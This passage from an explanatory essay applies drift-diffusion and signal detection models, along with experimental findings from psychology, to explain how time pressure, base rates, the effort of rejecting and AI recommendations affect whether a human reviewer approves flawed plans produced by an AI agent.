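| A reward for speed | The engineer's manager praises short review times | Both thresholds are lower from the start |
| A known deadline for responding | The agent needs an answer within ten minutes | The thresholds fall as time runs out, or growing urgency pushes the tally toward them |
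| A cut in viewing time | The plan disappears from the screen after two minutes | Less evidence is available, whatever the thresholds |

When a decision has a known deadline, it is better to start with high thresholds and lower them as the deadline approaches than to keep them fixed. With A fixed at 3, the engineer would still be undecided on 42% of plans after 5 seconds. With A fixed at 1, she would be undecided on only about 0.1%, but she would typically decide within a second and leave most of the available time unused. Frazier and Yu proved that for a large class of deadlines, including ones whose timing is uncertain, the best threshold declines steadily over time.

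When the threshold falls as the deadline approaches, the last decisions are the least reliable, so a slow approval is not necessarily a careful one. In the worked example, a decision is right 95% of the time when the threshold is still at 3, but only 73% of the time once it has fallen to 1.

A cut in viewing time works differently, because the engineer can't make up for missing evidence by raising her thresholds. If the evidence stops after T seconds and she then picks whichever answer the tally favours, her d' is 2(v/s)√T. With the same drift and noise as before, 4 seconds of viewing give a d' of 2 and 16% errors, while 1 second gives a d' of 1 and 31% errors. To get down to 4.7% errors, she would need to view every plan for 11.2 seconds, about twice the 5.4 seconds she needs on average when she can stop whenever she likes.

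*Not all Speed-Accuracy Trade-Off Manipulations Have the Same Psychological Effect* (Katsimpokis, Hawkins and van Maanen, 2020) compared the effects of deadlines and instructions to hurry on the same people. In the first of three experiments, 24 participants judged which way a cloud of dots was moving. In different blocks of trials, the researchers told them to be fast or accurate, with or without a 1.35-second limit.

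| Instruction | Deadline | Mean response time | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be accurate | None | 784 ms | 89% |
| Be accurate | 1.35 s | 564 ms | 84% |
| Be fast | None | 571 ms | 78% |
| Be fast | 1.35 s | 494 ms | 72% |

People who were trying to be accurate before a deadline took about as long as people who were just trying to be fast, but they were right six percentage points more often. This may be because of feedback, rather than because a deadline does less harm than praise for speed, since only people with the accuracy instruction in this experiment learned whether their answers were right. In the third experiment, 24 other people judged which of two circles flashed more often, and everyone got feedback on accuracy. Their answers were 76% correct both with the accuracy instruction and the same deadline (613 ms) and with the speed instruction and no deadline (647 ms). Giving everyone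 feedback may explain why the accuracy advantage disappeared, but the change of task may also have contributed.

Katsimpokis and colleagues fitted diffusion models to data from three experiments. In all three, the speed instruction lowered the initial threshold, and deadlines made the threshold fall faster. This matches the table of pressures above, except that deadlines also lowered the initial threshold in the first two experiments. The dots also vanished when the deadline passed, so the deadline limited viewing time as well as response time.

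People also have to know roughly when a deadline will come. In *Caution in decision-making under time pressure is mediated by timing ability* (2019), Miletić and van Maanen asked 47 students to reproduce a 1.5-second interval 300 times, and then to judge flashing circles with a 1.5-second deadline. Students gained one point for a correct answer, lost one for a wrong answer and lost three for missing the deadline, so a blind guess was better than no answer. Students with a more precise sense of time answered more slowly and more accurately, and were more cautious according to the fitted model. They also accumulated evidence for the correct answer faster, so some of their advantage may come from general ability or attention.

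If pressure lowers the thresholds, decisions that take equally long may differ in reliability. *Dynamic combination of sensory and reward information under time pressure* compares decisions with similar response times and reports lower accuracy under greater pressure. In simulations, lower thresholds alone could reproduce this effect, and urgency or falling thresholds could amplify it. A two-minute approval may therefore rest on better evidence when the person had ten minutes to spare than when they were rushing.

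### Does pressure change only the thresholds?

Ratcliff and McKoon have defended the standard account, in which hurrying lowers only the thresholds. Several studies that Smith and Lilburn discuss found lower drift rates as well.

In *Time pressure affects the efficiency of perceptual processing in decisions under conflict* (Dambacher and Hübner, 2014), 16 students decided whether a digit was odd or even while ignoring the digits on either side of it. The display lasted 165 milliseconds in every condition, so the deadlines limited only the time students had to respond. Students earned points for correct answers given within the deadline.

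| Deadline | Errors | Mean time of correct answers | Fitted threshold | Fitted drift from the middle digit | Fitted non-decision time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 650 ms | 8.3% | 458 ms | 0.051 | 0.168 | 299 ms |
| 550 ms | 13.4% | 431 ms | 0.048 | 0.119 | 274 ms |
| 450 ms | 22.5% | 389 ms | 0.046 | 0.067 | 236 ms |

Between the longest and the shortest deadline, the threshold fell by only 10%, while the drift from the middle digit fell by 60%. Non-decision time fell by 63 milliseconds, almost as much as the response time. Dambacher and Hübner suggest that hurried people spent less time filtering out the irrelevant digits, and so had poorer evidence. White and colleagues had earlier found little sign of changes in the drift rate in a similar task, but they told people to be fast instead of setting deadlines, which Dambacher and Hübner think may have put people under too little pressure.

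Katsimpokis and colleagues also found lower drift rates, in all three experiments under the speed instruction and in two of the three under deadlines. If the fitted values are right, hurried reviewers stop earlier and also get less evidence from each moment of looking.

Twenty people judged the direction of moving dots, with a time limit of either 1.6 seconds or about half a second. A standard diffusion model fitted to their behaviour gave the usual result, with a drift rate 12% lower and a non-decision time 162 milliseconds shorter under the short limit. But the drift rate was 39% higher under the short limit in the neurally informed model, which takes some of its values from recordings of electrical brain activity instead of estimating them all from choices and response times. In that model, the part of non-decision time spent on carrying out the response was only 29 milliseconds shorter,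 and the moment when people began to accumulate evidence did not reliably change.

The two models disagree because of urgency. In the recordings, preparation for a hand movement began to build before the dots could have given any evidence, especially under the short limit. The neurally informed model therefore includes an urgency signal that pushes both answers toward their thresholds regardless of the evidence. The standard model has no such signal, so when people answer quickly and often wrongly, it attributes part of this pattern to weaker evidence. Simulations supported this explanation, because the standard model got both the drift rate and the non-decision time wrong on simulated data that included urgency and early accumulation.

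The neurally informed model also fitted the behaviour better with a similar number of free parameters. A separate brain signal that tracks accumulated evidence, which the researchers had not used to build the model, rose more steeply before responses under the short limit. People earned about 12% more points in that condition, so a larger reward might have made them try harder, but several checks gave evidence against this. These results come from one experiment with one kind of stimulus. Dambacher and Hübner's students also had to ignore misleading digits, so time pressure might sharpen attention in a simple task but disrupt it in a harder one like theirs.

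Other recordings suggest that pressure changes how people turn a judgment into a movement. In *Under pressure in the Eriksen flanker task (2025)*, pressure affected motor processes and the links between vision and movement. This fits the idea of urgency, but moving a finger faster would hardly matter to someone who spends minutes on a plan.

All of these accounts agree that hurried people commit on less evidence. They disagree about whether the evidence itself gets worse.

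### When early evidence misleads

The formulas above assume that evidence favors the correct answer on average from the start. Tasks with distracting information break this assumption. In *How time pressure disrupts inhibitory control*, people identified a target surrounded by other symbols. Time pressure lowered accuracy from 97.1% to 95.8% when those symbols suggested the wrong answer, but had no reliable effect when they suggested the right one.

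With stronger time pressure, people can do worse than guessing. *Urgency overpowers cognitive control by amplifying cognitive processing asymmetries* reports below-chance performance in an urgent version of this task when the surrounding symbols conflict with the target. People respond to whatever stands out before they have focused on the target. In drift-diffusion terms, the drift points toward the wrong threshold at first and reverses later, so lowering the threshold causes more errors than the simple error formula predicts.

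*The time-course of distractor-based activation modulates effects of speed-accuracy tradeoffs* compares two tasks with distracting information. When people emphasised speed, the delay caused by conflicting information grew in one task and shrank in the other. The proposed explanation is that the distracting information builds up at different times in the two tasks.

A plan with a confident summary and a dangerous eleventh step could mislead an engineer in a similar way. If she decides after reading only the summary, her evidence is incomplete and also points toward approval. These experiments used simple symbols and responses that took well under a second, so they show that such a reversal is possible but don't establish that it is common in reviews.

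### Do thresholds really fall during a decision?

Falling thresholds make sense before a deadline, but that doesn't prove people have them. As evidence, researchers look for slow decisions that are less accurate than fast ones, and for fewer very slow decisions than fixed thresholds would produce.

The first sign, slow errors, can also occur with fixed thresholds. Ratcliff's 1978 model produced them by letting the drift rate vary between trials. Several comparisons of such models with falling-threshold models have found little or no advantage for falling thresholds.

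Katsimpokis and colleagues allowed for this by letting the drift rate vary in both kinds of model. The best model in each of their three experiments had falling thresholds as well as a varying drift rate. The model with fixed thresholds predicted too many very slow responses. But once starting points or non-decision times could also vary between trials, fixed thresholds often did better than falling ones, although no fixed-threshold model beat the best model overall.

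The estimated rate at which thresholds fall is also unreliable, because a model can often fit the same response times with a longer non-decision time and a different pattern of falling thresholds. Brain recordings can help by providing a separate measure of non-decision time. In two sets of data, models that used such a measure fitted behaviour better with falling thresholds than with fixed ones, even when people had been told to be accurate. Together with the early build-up of movement preparation, this is fairly good evidence that urgency is real in laboratory tasks.

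It is less clear that people use urgency in the best possible way. If they did, those with a poor sense of time would lower their thresholds earlier to avoid missing the deadline. In a second experiment, Miletić and van Maanen found evidence that thresholds fell, but no relation between how far they fell and how precisely people judged time. People may grow impatient without calculating how much time they have left.

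### From half a second to several minutes

Wald's argument does not depend on how long a decision takes. An observation can be a flash of light or a paragraph about a database, and a reviewer who stops after fewer observations will make more errors as long as the evidence is noisy and points the right way on average. The case for lowering one's standard of evidence before a deadline also applies to longer decisions, because at some point a decision on weak evidence is better than no decision. However, nobody can infer the size of the effects from a deadline of 450 milliseconds, such as how many flaws an engineer will miss if she gets five minutes instead of ten. Katsimpokis and colleagues call for tests of whether their results extend to more complex decisions.

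Laboratory participants also learn their deadline over hundreds of repetitions, and often get feedback after every answer. The engineer may know only that her colleagues want the migration finished before lunch, and she may never find out which flawed plans she approved. This makes it much harder for her to adjust her thresholds to the time available or to the consequences of her mistakes.

The biggest assumption is that evidence arrives at a steady rate. In the fixed-viewing formula, doubling the time raises d' by about 41% because each moment adds new information. But what the engineer looks at can matter more than how long she looks, since rereading the same step may add almost no information, while opening the backup log may settle the question at once.

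A flaw may also be in a part of the plan that the reviewer doesn't have time to read. Suppose a plan has 20 steps, the flaw is equally likely to be in any one of them, and she has time to read the first 12. In 40% of flawed plans, she never reaches the flaw, so neither being better at spotting flaws nor setting a higher decision threshold will help her find it. In the simple diffusion model, less viewing time raises misses and false rejections equally. Here, if she approves plans that look fine as far as she has read, running out of time adds misses but no false rejections.

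## Why would haste favour approval over rejection?

Lower thresholds alone don't favour approval, so haste can only increase approvals if something else already biases the decision towards approval. The two main candidates are the engineer's belief that most plans are sound and the extra work of rejecting a plan.

### A head start toward approval

Suppose that 10% of plans are flawed and the engineer knows it. Before she reads a plan, the odds that it is sound are 9 to 1. Each clue then multiplies or divides these odds. Multiplying numbers adds their logarithms, so her tally x can be the natural logarithm of the odds, or log-odds. It starts at x0 = ln 9, about 2.2, instead of at 0. Positive values now favour approval, so the "approve" threshold is at +B and the "reject" threshold is at −B.

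B depends on how many errors she tolerates. If she accepts being wrong 1% of the time, she needs odds of 99 to 1 before she decides either way, so B is ln 99, or 4.6. She starts 2.4 units from approving and 6.8 units from rejecting.

Her miss rate follows from a property of the odds. Among flawed plans, the odds that a plan is sound stay at 9 on average while she reads, because a few misleadingly good plans balance the many whose odds sink toward zero. By the time she decides, a share p of the flawed plans has reached odds of 99, and she approves them. The rest have reached 1/99. So 99p + (1 − p)/99 must equal 9, which makes p about 9%. For any starting point and threshold:

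P(approve | flawed) = (e^x0 − e^−B) / (e^B − e^−B)

The same reasoning about sound plans gives her false-rejection rate:

P(reject | sound) = (e^−x0 − e^−B) / (e^B − e^−B)

With the same drift rate and noise as before (0.5 per second and 1), her record depends on her tolerance for error like this:

| Errors tolerated | B | Misses | False rejections | Plans approved | d' | c | Mean decision time |
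|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | ln 99 | 9% | 0.1% | 91% | 4.4 | 0.9 | 5.5 s |
| 2% | ln 49 | 18% | 0.2% | 92% | 3.8 | 1.0 | 4.0 s |
| 5% | ln 19 | 47% | 0.3% | 94% | 2.8 | 1.3 | 1.8 s |
| 10% | ln 9 | 100% | 0% | 100% | – | – | 0 s |

When she raises the error rate she tolerates from 1% to 5%, she approves almost half of the flawed plans but wrongly rejects only about one sound plan in 300. At 10%, she starts at the "approve" threshold, so she approves every plan without looking at it.

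Her d' falls and her c rises together, and both changes have the same cause, which is that she stops sooner.

Her response times would give a clue to this. Almost all of her fastest decisions are approvals, because the tally has much less distance to cover to reach the approval threshold. When she tolerates 5% error, her misses take 1.4 seconds on average and her false rejections take 7.7. At 1%, they take 4.8 and 12.6 seconds. However, she approves sound plans just as quickly as flawed ones. As long as her thresholds stay fixed, her quick approvals are also as reliable as her slow ones, so a single fast approval is poor evidence of a mistake.

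All of this assumes that her starting point stays at ln 9 when the thresholds move closer. Keeping it fixed makes sense if it represents her belief about the plans, since being in a hurry doesn't make flaws rarer. If the starting point instead moved with the thresholds, so that it stayed 74% of the way from "reject" to "approve", as it is when B is ln 99, she would approve only about 74% of plans under extreme haste.

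### Do hurried people fall back on what they expect?

A study of generosity gives some of the clearest evidence that haste can exaggerate an existing leaning. In *Biased sequential sampling underlies the effects of time pressure and delay* (Chen and Krajbich, 2018), 102 people each made 200 choices about dividing money with a stranger. One choice was between taking 95 and leaving the stranger 18, or taking 85 and leaving 21. People had to answer some questions within two seconds, had to look at others for ten seconds before answering, and could take as long as they liked over the rest.

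People who were generous without a time limit became more generous under the two-second limit, and selfish people became more selfish. The ten-second delay had weaker effects in the opposite direction. Chen and Krajbich then simulated people who started midway between the thresholds. Halving the distance between the thresholds moved the simulated choices toward 50–50, unlike the real participants' choices. Simulated people who started nearer their usual choice became more extreme, as the real participants did.

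The fitted starting points matched the effects of pressure. On a scale from 0 (the generous threshold) to 1 (the selfish one), the group that was more selfish under pressure than after a delay started at 0.55, and the group that was more generous under pressure started at 0.40. Chen and Krajbich estimated these values only from choices without a time limit, because the time limits distorted response times too much for the model. The match is more convincing because the starting points and the effects of pressure came from different choices, but nobody checked whether the starting points stayed the same under pressure. The experiment shows that pressure amplified a preference, but it can't show how pressure affects misses, because neither way of dividing the money was correct.

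The engineer's leaning toward approval would have to come from how often plans are flawed. In *What cognitive processes drive response biases?*, Leite and Ratcliff (2011) asked people to judge whether a grid contained a low or a high number of asterisks, and told them before each block how many grids of each kind to expect. When one kind was three times as common as the other, people gave the common answer faster and more accurately. Fitting the model to these results required moving the starting point toward that answer, with hardly any change in how people read the evidence.

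Other participants saw equal numbers of both kinds of grid but earned different amounts for them. For example, they might gain 3 points for answering "low" and lose 3 for answering "high" on a grid with few asterisks, but gain or lose only 1 point on a grid with many. Because errors on one kind of grid mattered three times as much, an ideal participant's starting point should have moved as far as it would with the 3-to-1 frequencies, but the participants' starting points moved less. If reviewers are similar, a long run of sound plans may influence them more than a warning that misses have serious consequences. The first experiment had only four people in each of these conditions, but the second produced the same pattern.

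Leite and Ratcliff also changed the number of asterisks that counted as "high", which altered the zero point of the drift rate instead of the starting point. Haste has a different effect under this kind of bias. The engineer might instead start midway between the thresholds but read every plan charitably, so that her tally drifts toward "approve" at 0.8 per second for sound plans and toward "reject" at only 0.2 per second for flawed ones. If her thresholds fall from 3 to 1, her misses rise from 23% to 40%, but her false rejections rise from 1% to 17%. If 10% of plans are flawed, her approval rate falls from 92% to 79%. So a reviewer whose reading of the evidence is biased toward approval may approve less often in a hurry.

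It therefore matters whether expectations act on the starting point or the drift rate, and researchers disagree about this. In Diaz, Pisauro and colleagues (2024), *Prior probability biases perceptual choices by modulating the accumulation rate*, 16 people classified noisy pictures as faces or cars after a cue told them that one was 70% likely or that both were equally likely. The researchers used recordings of electrical brain activity to estimate how good the evidence was on each trial. When the model included these estimates, the cue acted mainly through the drift rate and much less through the starting point. Everyone had the same 1.25 seconds to respond, though, so the experiment doesn't show what more or less haste would have done.

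A bias in the drift rate can still favour the expected answer under pressure if the pressure limits viewing time. In *The effect of stimulus presentation time on bias*, Ngo and Donkin (2019) showed people grids of black and white circles for 0 to 200 milliseconds. People judged which colour was more common, knowing that in some blocks two thirds of the grids had the same answer. Their starting point moved toward the likelier answer by about the same amount at every viewing time. Their drift rate also favoured that answer, more strongly the less time they had to look. At 67 milliseconds or less, their tally drifted toward the expected colour even when the other colour was more common.

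The drift appeared even on trials with no grid, and so no evidence to accumulate. Ngo and Donkin suggest that expectations may determine the drift rate at first, until information from the grid takes over. If so, someone who stops early acts mostly on expectation, and the result resembles a shifted starting point.

Brain recordings from faster decisions also suggest that a single fixed head start is too simple an explanation. In *Multiphasic value biases in fast-paced decisions*, 17 people judged the direction of moving dots under tight deadlines, with one direction worth 30 points and the other 10. People began preparing the movement for the valuable answer before the dots appeared, giving it a head start. Preparation for the less valuable answer then rose more steeply, so it partly caught up. Just after the dots appeared, preparation swung briefly back toward the valuable answer before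 the direction of the dots became the main influence. Overall, people were still faster and more accurate when the valuable answer was correct. This sequence lasted about a second, and nothing suggests that somebody reading a plan goes through the same phases.

The evidence that people rely on expectations is therefore much stronger than the evidence about how they do so. Chen and Krajbich's result is especially useful because lower thresholds would not normally make choices more extreme if the only bias were in the drift rate.

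### How much evidence should it take to reject?

A leaning toward approval isn't necessarily a mistake. If most plans are sound, the engineer ought to need more evidence to reject one than to approve it. Signal detection theory gives the best cutoff exactly. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence would be if the plan were flawed than if it were sound. She should reject when

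likelihood ratio > (P(sound) / P(flawed)) × (cost of a false rejection / cost of a miss)

A reviewer who has read the plan should reject it if approving has a higher expected loss than rejecting.

When both kinds of distribution are equally wide, the best criterion c is the natural logarithm of this cutoff divided by d'. With d' = 2:

| Flawed plans | A miss costs, compared with a false rejection | Likelihood-ratio cutoff | Best c | Catches | False rejections |
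|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | The same | 9 | 1.1 | 46% | 2% |
| 10% | 9 times as much | 1 | 0 | 84% | 16% |
| 10% | 100 times as much | 0.09 | −1.2 | 99% | 58% |
| 1% | The same | 99 | 2.3 | 10% | 0.05% |
| 1% | 100 times as much | 0.99 | 0 | 84% | 16% |

If approving a flawed plan is as bad as rejecting a sound one, and 1% of plans are flawed, the reviewer who does the least harm misses nine out of ten flawed plans. A stricter reviewer who is equally good at telling the two apart would catch more flawed plans but do more harm overall by rejecting sound ones. However, if approving a flawed plan is 100 times as bad as rejecting a sound one, the first reviewer is far too lenient.

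The engineer's usual criterion of 0.5 corresponds to a cutoff of 2.7. With 10% of plans flawed, that cutoff is right if a miss is 3.3 times as bad as a false rejection. It would be hard to defend if a flaw could delete every customer record.

Time doesn't appear in the formula, but haste changes the best criterion by lowering d'. When the evidence is weaker, a sensible person relies more on what she knew beforehand. If hurrying halves her d' to 1 in the first row of the table, the cutoff stays at 9 but the best c doubles to 2.2, and she should then catch only 4.5% of flawed plans. In the third row, the same loss of d' instead lowers her best c to −2.4, so she should reject 97% of sound plans and practically all of the flawed ones.

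An ideal reviewer who runs out of time moves toward the answer she would give without seeing the plan. With no evidence at all, she should pick the answer with the lower expected harm. If 10% of plans are flawed, she should approve when both errors are equally bad, but reject when approving a flawed plan is 100 times as bad as rejecting a sound one.

### When quick approval is reasonable

Checking also takes time. Suppose the drift rate and noise are the same as above, and both errors are equally bad. If 10% of plans are flawed, the engineer should approve every plan unseen when an error is less bad than losing about 27 seconds. If only 1% are flawed, that limit rises to about 3.6 minutes, because she would have to read so many sound plans to find one flaw.

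The same reasoning applies to searching by hand. *No stone unturned* argues that exhaustive checking isn't optimal when targets are rare, and describes evidence that people spend less time examining each object in that case. So someone who approves quickly may have learned that flaws are uncommon.

That justification fails if she has the wrong base rate. Suppose the engineer believes that 1% of plans are flawed when the true figure is 10%, perhaps because the agent used to be given easier work. She wants to be wrong only 0.5% of the time, so she sets B at ln 199. But she starts at ln 99 instead of ln 9, so she misses 50% of flawed plans. Her actual error rate is 5%, ten times what she intended. With the same thresholds and the true base rate, she would have missed 4.5% of flawed plans. Without feedback, she has little reason to revise her belief about the base rate.

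Quick approval can also be reasonable for her and bad for everyone else. If a bad migration harms the customers as much as losing an hour of work, the best threshold is again about 7.5. She would spend an average of 11.5 seconds on each plan and miss 0.5% of flawed plans. But if the only consequence of a miss for her is 20 seconds of embarrassment, her best option is to approve everything unread. She saves 11.5 seconds per plan, and the customers lose an average of six minutes. Telling her to think more carefully won't help much, because she is already right about what is best for her.

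### The effort of rejecting

Rejecting an item usually takes more work than approving it. The engineer can approve a plan with one click, but if she rejects it she has to explain the problem and later read a new version. The extra work makes approval more attractive, whatever she thinks of the plan.

Even a small physical effort can bias a judgment without the person noticing. Hagura, Haggard and Diedrichsen (2017), in *Perceptual decisions are biased by the cost to act*, had people push a handle with the left or right hand to report whether dots were moving left or right. The researchers gradually made the left handle harder to move, until it resisted 1.8 times as strongly as the right one. They analysed only participants who said they had not noticed. In the first experiment, these ten people came to answer "left" and "right" equally often only when about 4% more of the dots were moving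 left.

The bias carried over to spoken answers, which took equal effort in both directions. In one experiment, people pushed handles in some trials and in others said "yes" or "no" to whether dots were moving in a given direction. They became more reluctant to report the direction that had been harder to answer by hand, but their d' didn't change reliably. The bias began to fade over a few spoken answers in a row.

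Hagura and colleagues also fitted a diffusion model to the manual answers of all 45 participants in their four experiments. The starting point moved toward the easier answer, by a median of 5.6%, and the drift rate showed no reliable change. Wrong answers in the easier direction were also quick, which fits a shift in starting point. The engineer's quick misses would fit the same pattern if the effort of rejecting moved her starting point toward approval.

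In *Motor Cost Influences Perceptual Decisions*, people judging which way dots were moving also favoured the answer that took less effort to give, even though this made their answers worse. The bias was as large as if an extra 6.6% of the dots had moved in that direction. *Reaching Distance Influences Perceptual Decisions* reports the same effect when people judged the tilt of a still pattern. These experiments don't show that writing a comment on a plan has the same effect as pushing a stiff handle. Writing a comment may have a larger effect because it takes minutes, or a smaller one because the engineer knows about the extra effort and can correct for it.

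The effect of deliberately avoiding the work is easier to calculate. Suppose a miss is as bad as losing 20 minutes, a false rejection is as bad as losing 2, and 10% of plans are flawed. The best cutoff is 9 × 2/20 = 0.9. With d' = 2, she should catch 85% of flawed plans. Now suppose she needs 3 minutes to write up any rejection, right or wrong. A false rejection is then as bad as losing 5 minutes, and catching a flaw saves her only 17. Her cutoff rises to 9 × 5/17, or 2.6, and she catches only 70% of flawed plans.

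A deadline can make this worse. If an urgent task makes each minute of writing count double, her 3 minutes count as 6. If the other factors stay the same, the cutoff rises to 5.1 and her catch rate falls to 57%. Haste then favours approval even if she reads the whole plan and sees the flaws as clearly as ever. It would not do so if approving took as much writing as rejecting.

### What happens when flaws are rare

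Psychologists have studied rare targets most thoroughly in visual search, where people look for something like a weapon in an X-ray of a bag. Saying that no target is there corresponds to approving the item. When targets become rare, people miss a larger share of them, which is called the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7% of targets when 50% of the pictures contained one, and 30% when 1% did.

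The increase comes mainly from reluctance to report a target. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared searches in which targets appeared about half the time with searches in which they appeared at most 30% of the time. The criterion was much higher when targets were rare, with a standardised difference of 1.80, but sensitivity did not reliably differ. Moving the starting point would have roughly the same effect in the engineer's case. If B stays at ln 99 and the share of flawed plans falls from 50% to 10%, her c rises from 0 to 0.9, while her d' drops only from 4.7 to 4.4.

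The true difference may be smaller than 1.80. Small studies tended to report larger shifts, which can happen if studies with weak results go unpublished. Caruso and colleagues could also analyse fewer than half of the roughly 140 comparisons that met their criteria. The shift was larger when people learned after every picture whether they had been right. When targets are rare, this feedback mostly confirms that there was nothing to find. In some classification tasks without feedback, people have instead counted more things as members of a category after it became rare. The engineer rarely learns whether she was right, so experiments with constant feedback could exaggerate how far rare flaws would shift her criterion.

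The rarity of a target also affects professionals' decisions. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* describes a study by Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe in which expert readers missed 30% of cancers in ordinary clinical screening, where cancer is rare, but only 12% of the same cancers in a set of images where cancer was common. According to the article, the effect is probably adaptive under most circumstances, but perhaps less so in medical screening. That agrees with the formula for the best cutoff, since a missed cancer is far worse than an unnecessary second look.

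Rewards may weaken the low-prevalence effect, as *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports. Most of these experiments vary how common the target is, not how hurried people are. If haste strengthened people's reliance on expectations, rare targets should raise the criterion more when time is short. Caruso and colleagues predicted this, but found no reliable difference between studies with no time limit, limits of 8 to 12 seconds and limits under 6 seconds. They point out that tasks with short limits often have simpler displays, which may have hidden an effect. They also cite earlier work in which forcing people to wait before answering reduced the shift in criterion. The low-prevalence effect is therefore strong evidence that expectations favour approval, but only mixed evidence that haste makes them matter more.

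Reviewers can also hurry because flaws are rare. One influential account of visual search has two thresholds, one for how much evidence a person needs to call something a target and one for when to give up looking. When targets are rare, people may both demand more evidence and give up sooner. A manager might blame the deadline for quick approvals and many missed flaws when the reviewer stopped early because she hadn't found a flaw in weeks. However, *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* attributes misses of rare targets in moving displays to the evidence people need before they respond, rather than to giving up early.

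### When haste should favour rejection

The same model predicts hasty rejections if the reviewer expects most items to be flawed. Suppose 90% of plans are flawed and the engineer tolerates a 5% error rate. Her starting point is nearer "reject", so she wrongly rejects 47% of sound plans and approves only 0.3% of flawed ones. If she tolerates a 10% error rate, she rejects every plan without looking at it.

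A study of visual search partly confirms this prediction. Schneier on Security's *The Limits of Visual Inspection* quotes the summary of the study, in which Wolfe and Van Wert had people search simulated baggage. When 98% of the bags contained a target, people made more false alarms, as they should if they expect to find something. They also took much longer to give the rare answer, that a bag was clear, but they didn't report targets any faster. A moved starting point should have sped up the common answer as well as slowing the rare one.

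In a second experiment, Wolfe and Van Wert varied how common targets were over 1,000 trials. The criterion and the time people took to call a bag clear changed with target frequency, but sensitivity and the time they took to report a target did not. This may be because somebody who reports a weapon has to find it first, however likely it is to be there, while somebody who calls a bag clear has to decide when to stop looking. Similarly, a reviewer can reject a plan after finding one dangerous step, but can't approve it on the basis of any single step.

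Haste can also favour rejection when rejecting takes less effort. If the engineer could reject with one click but had to write a justification for every approval, a deadline would make rejecting more attractive. An AI's recommendation might also move her starting point toward either answer.

People in a hurry may also choose whatever seems safest, even if it isn't what they usually choose. In *Investigating the origin and consequences of endogenous default options*, people repeatedly chose between economic options, with the experiment designed so that they would choose one option most often. Time pressure made them choose the safe option more often, whichever option they had been choosing most. They drifted toward their most frequent choice with practice rather than under time pressure. In Chen and Krajbich's study, by contrast, time pressure strengthened people's usual tendency. For the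 engineer, the safe answer could be to reject a plan that might delete something, or to approve one that her manager is waiting for.

These explanations lead to different predictions about a queue of mostly flawed plans. If haste favours approval regardless of what reviewers expect, hurried reviewers should approve more of the queue than unhurried ones. If haste amplifies their expectations, hurried reviewers should reject more of the sound plans, and reject them quickly. Records of daily use could show whether these fast rejections happen, provided somebody has checked which plans were sound.

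## How does an AI's own recommendation enter the reviewer's judgment?

Suppose the engineer's company adds a second AI that checks each of the agent's plans and shows her either "approve" or "reject". The checker correctly classifies 90% of flawed plans and 90% of sound ones. If half of all plans are flawed, the odds are 9 to 1 that a plan marked "approve" is sound. She would face the same odds with no checker if only 10% of plans were flawed, so an ideal reviewer would treat the two situations alike.

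A real reviewer might use the recommendation in three ways. It might start her tally closer to the recommended answer. It might count as evidence and keep moving her tally toward that answer while she reads. Or it might change her criterion for each plan, so that she needs stronger signs of a flaw after "approve" than after "reject".

A head start and a steady push can produce the same decisions at different speeds. In this table, the checker shows "approve", the drift rate and noise are the same as before, and the thresholds allow a 1% error rate when there is no checker. The head start is ln 9, the ideal size, and the push is 0.25 per second.

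| | No checker | Head start | Steady push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed plans she misses | 1% | 9% | 9% |
| Sound plans she rejects | 1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Mean time of a miss | 9.0 s | 4.8 s | 15.0 s |
| Mean time of a catch | 9.0 s | 12.6 s | 15.0 s |
| Mean time to approve a sound plan | 9.0 s | 4.8 s | 6.1 s |

If the checker's recommendation gives the reviewer a head start toward one answer, she follows a wrong recommendation quickly and overrules it slowly. If the recommendation instead acts as a steady push, she is slow either way when it is wrong, because the checker and the plan push her in opposite directions.

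Signal detection theory doesn't model response times, so a shift in the criterion predicts only that reviewers will make fewer catches and fewer false rejections when the AI recommends "approve". The head start and the steady push both have this effect. Benk and Miller's finding that recommendations shifted people's criterion is therefore compatible with either.

### Speeding up one answer or slowing down the other

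The drift-diffusion model has a single tally, so evidence for one answer is also evidence against the other. In a race model, each answer has its own tally, and the first to reach its threshold wins. Advice can then speed up the tally for the recommended answer, slow down the tally for the other, or do both. In *An illustrative guide to expressing cognitive theories using evidence accumulation modelling*, Strickland, Boag and colleagues (2026) call the first effect excitation and the second inhibition.

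Suppose that both thresholds are at 10 and, ignoring noise, a flawed plan adds 2 units a second to "reject" and 1 to "approve". The engineer rejects it after 5 seconds. If the AI's wrong "approve" inhibits the "reject" tally, slowing it to 1.5 units a second, she still rejects the plan, but after 6.7 seconds. If the AI's recommendation instead excites the "approve" tally, adding 1.5 units a second, she approves the plan after 4 seconds. If she doesn't read the plan at all, inhibition alone can't produce an answer, but excitation leads her to approve it after 6.7 seconds.

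*Inhibitory cognitive control allows automated advice to improve accuracy while minimizing misuse* (Strickland, Heathcote and colleagues, 2021) tested for both effects in a simulated air traffic control task. Each of the 24 participants made 2,400 decisions about whether two aircraft would come too close to each other, with 8 seconds for each decision. For half of the decisions, they had an automated aid that was right 90% of the time, about as often as the participants were without it.

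| | Without the aid | With the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when the aid was right | 89% | 94% |
| Accuracy when the aid was wrong | 89% | 73% |
| Mean time of correct answers when the aid was right | 2.03 s | 2.08 s |
| Mean time of correct answers when the aid was wrong | 2.02 s | 2.48 s |

The figures without the aid come from matched pairs of aircraft. Overall, people were right about 92% of the time with the aid, slightly more often than they were without it or than the aid was on its own. The people who gained most from correct advice also tended to lose most from wrong advice.

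Right advice didn't make people faster, but wrong advice slowed their correct answers by almost half a second, which suggests that advice inhibits the answer it opposes. The fitted race model also showed some excitation but much stronger inhibition. The data did not support a version of the model in which advice gave one answer a head start.

However, the participants had good reason not to rely on the aid alone. The penalty for wrongly accepting its advice was nine times the penalty for wrongly rejecting it, and the instructions warned them that wrongly accepting would bring a substantially greater penalty. The researchers expect that people might use advice differently if the penalty for accepting bad advice were small.

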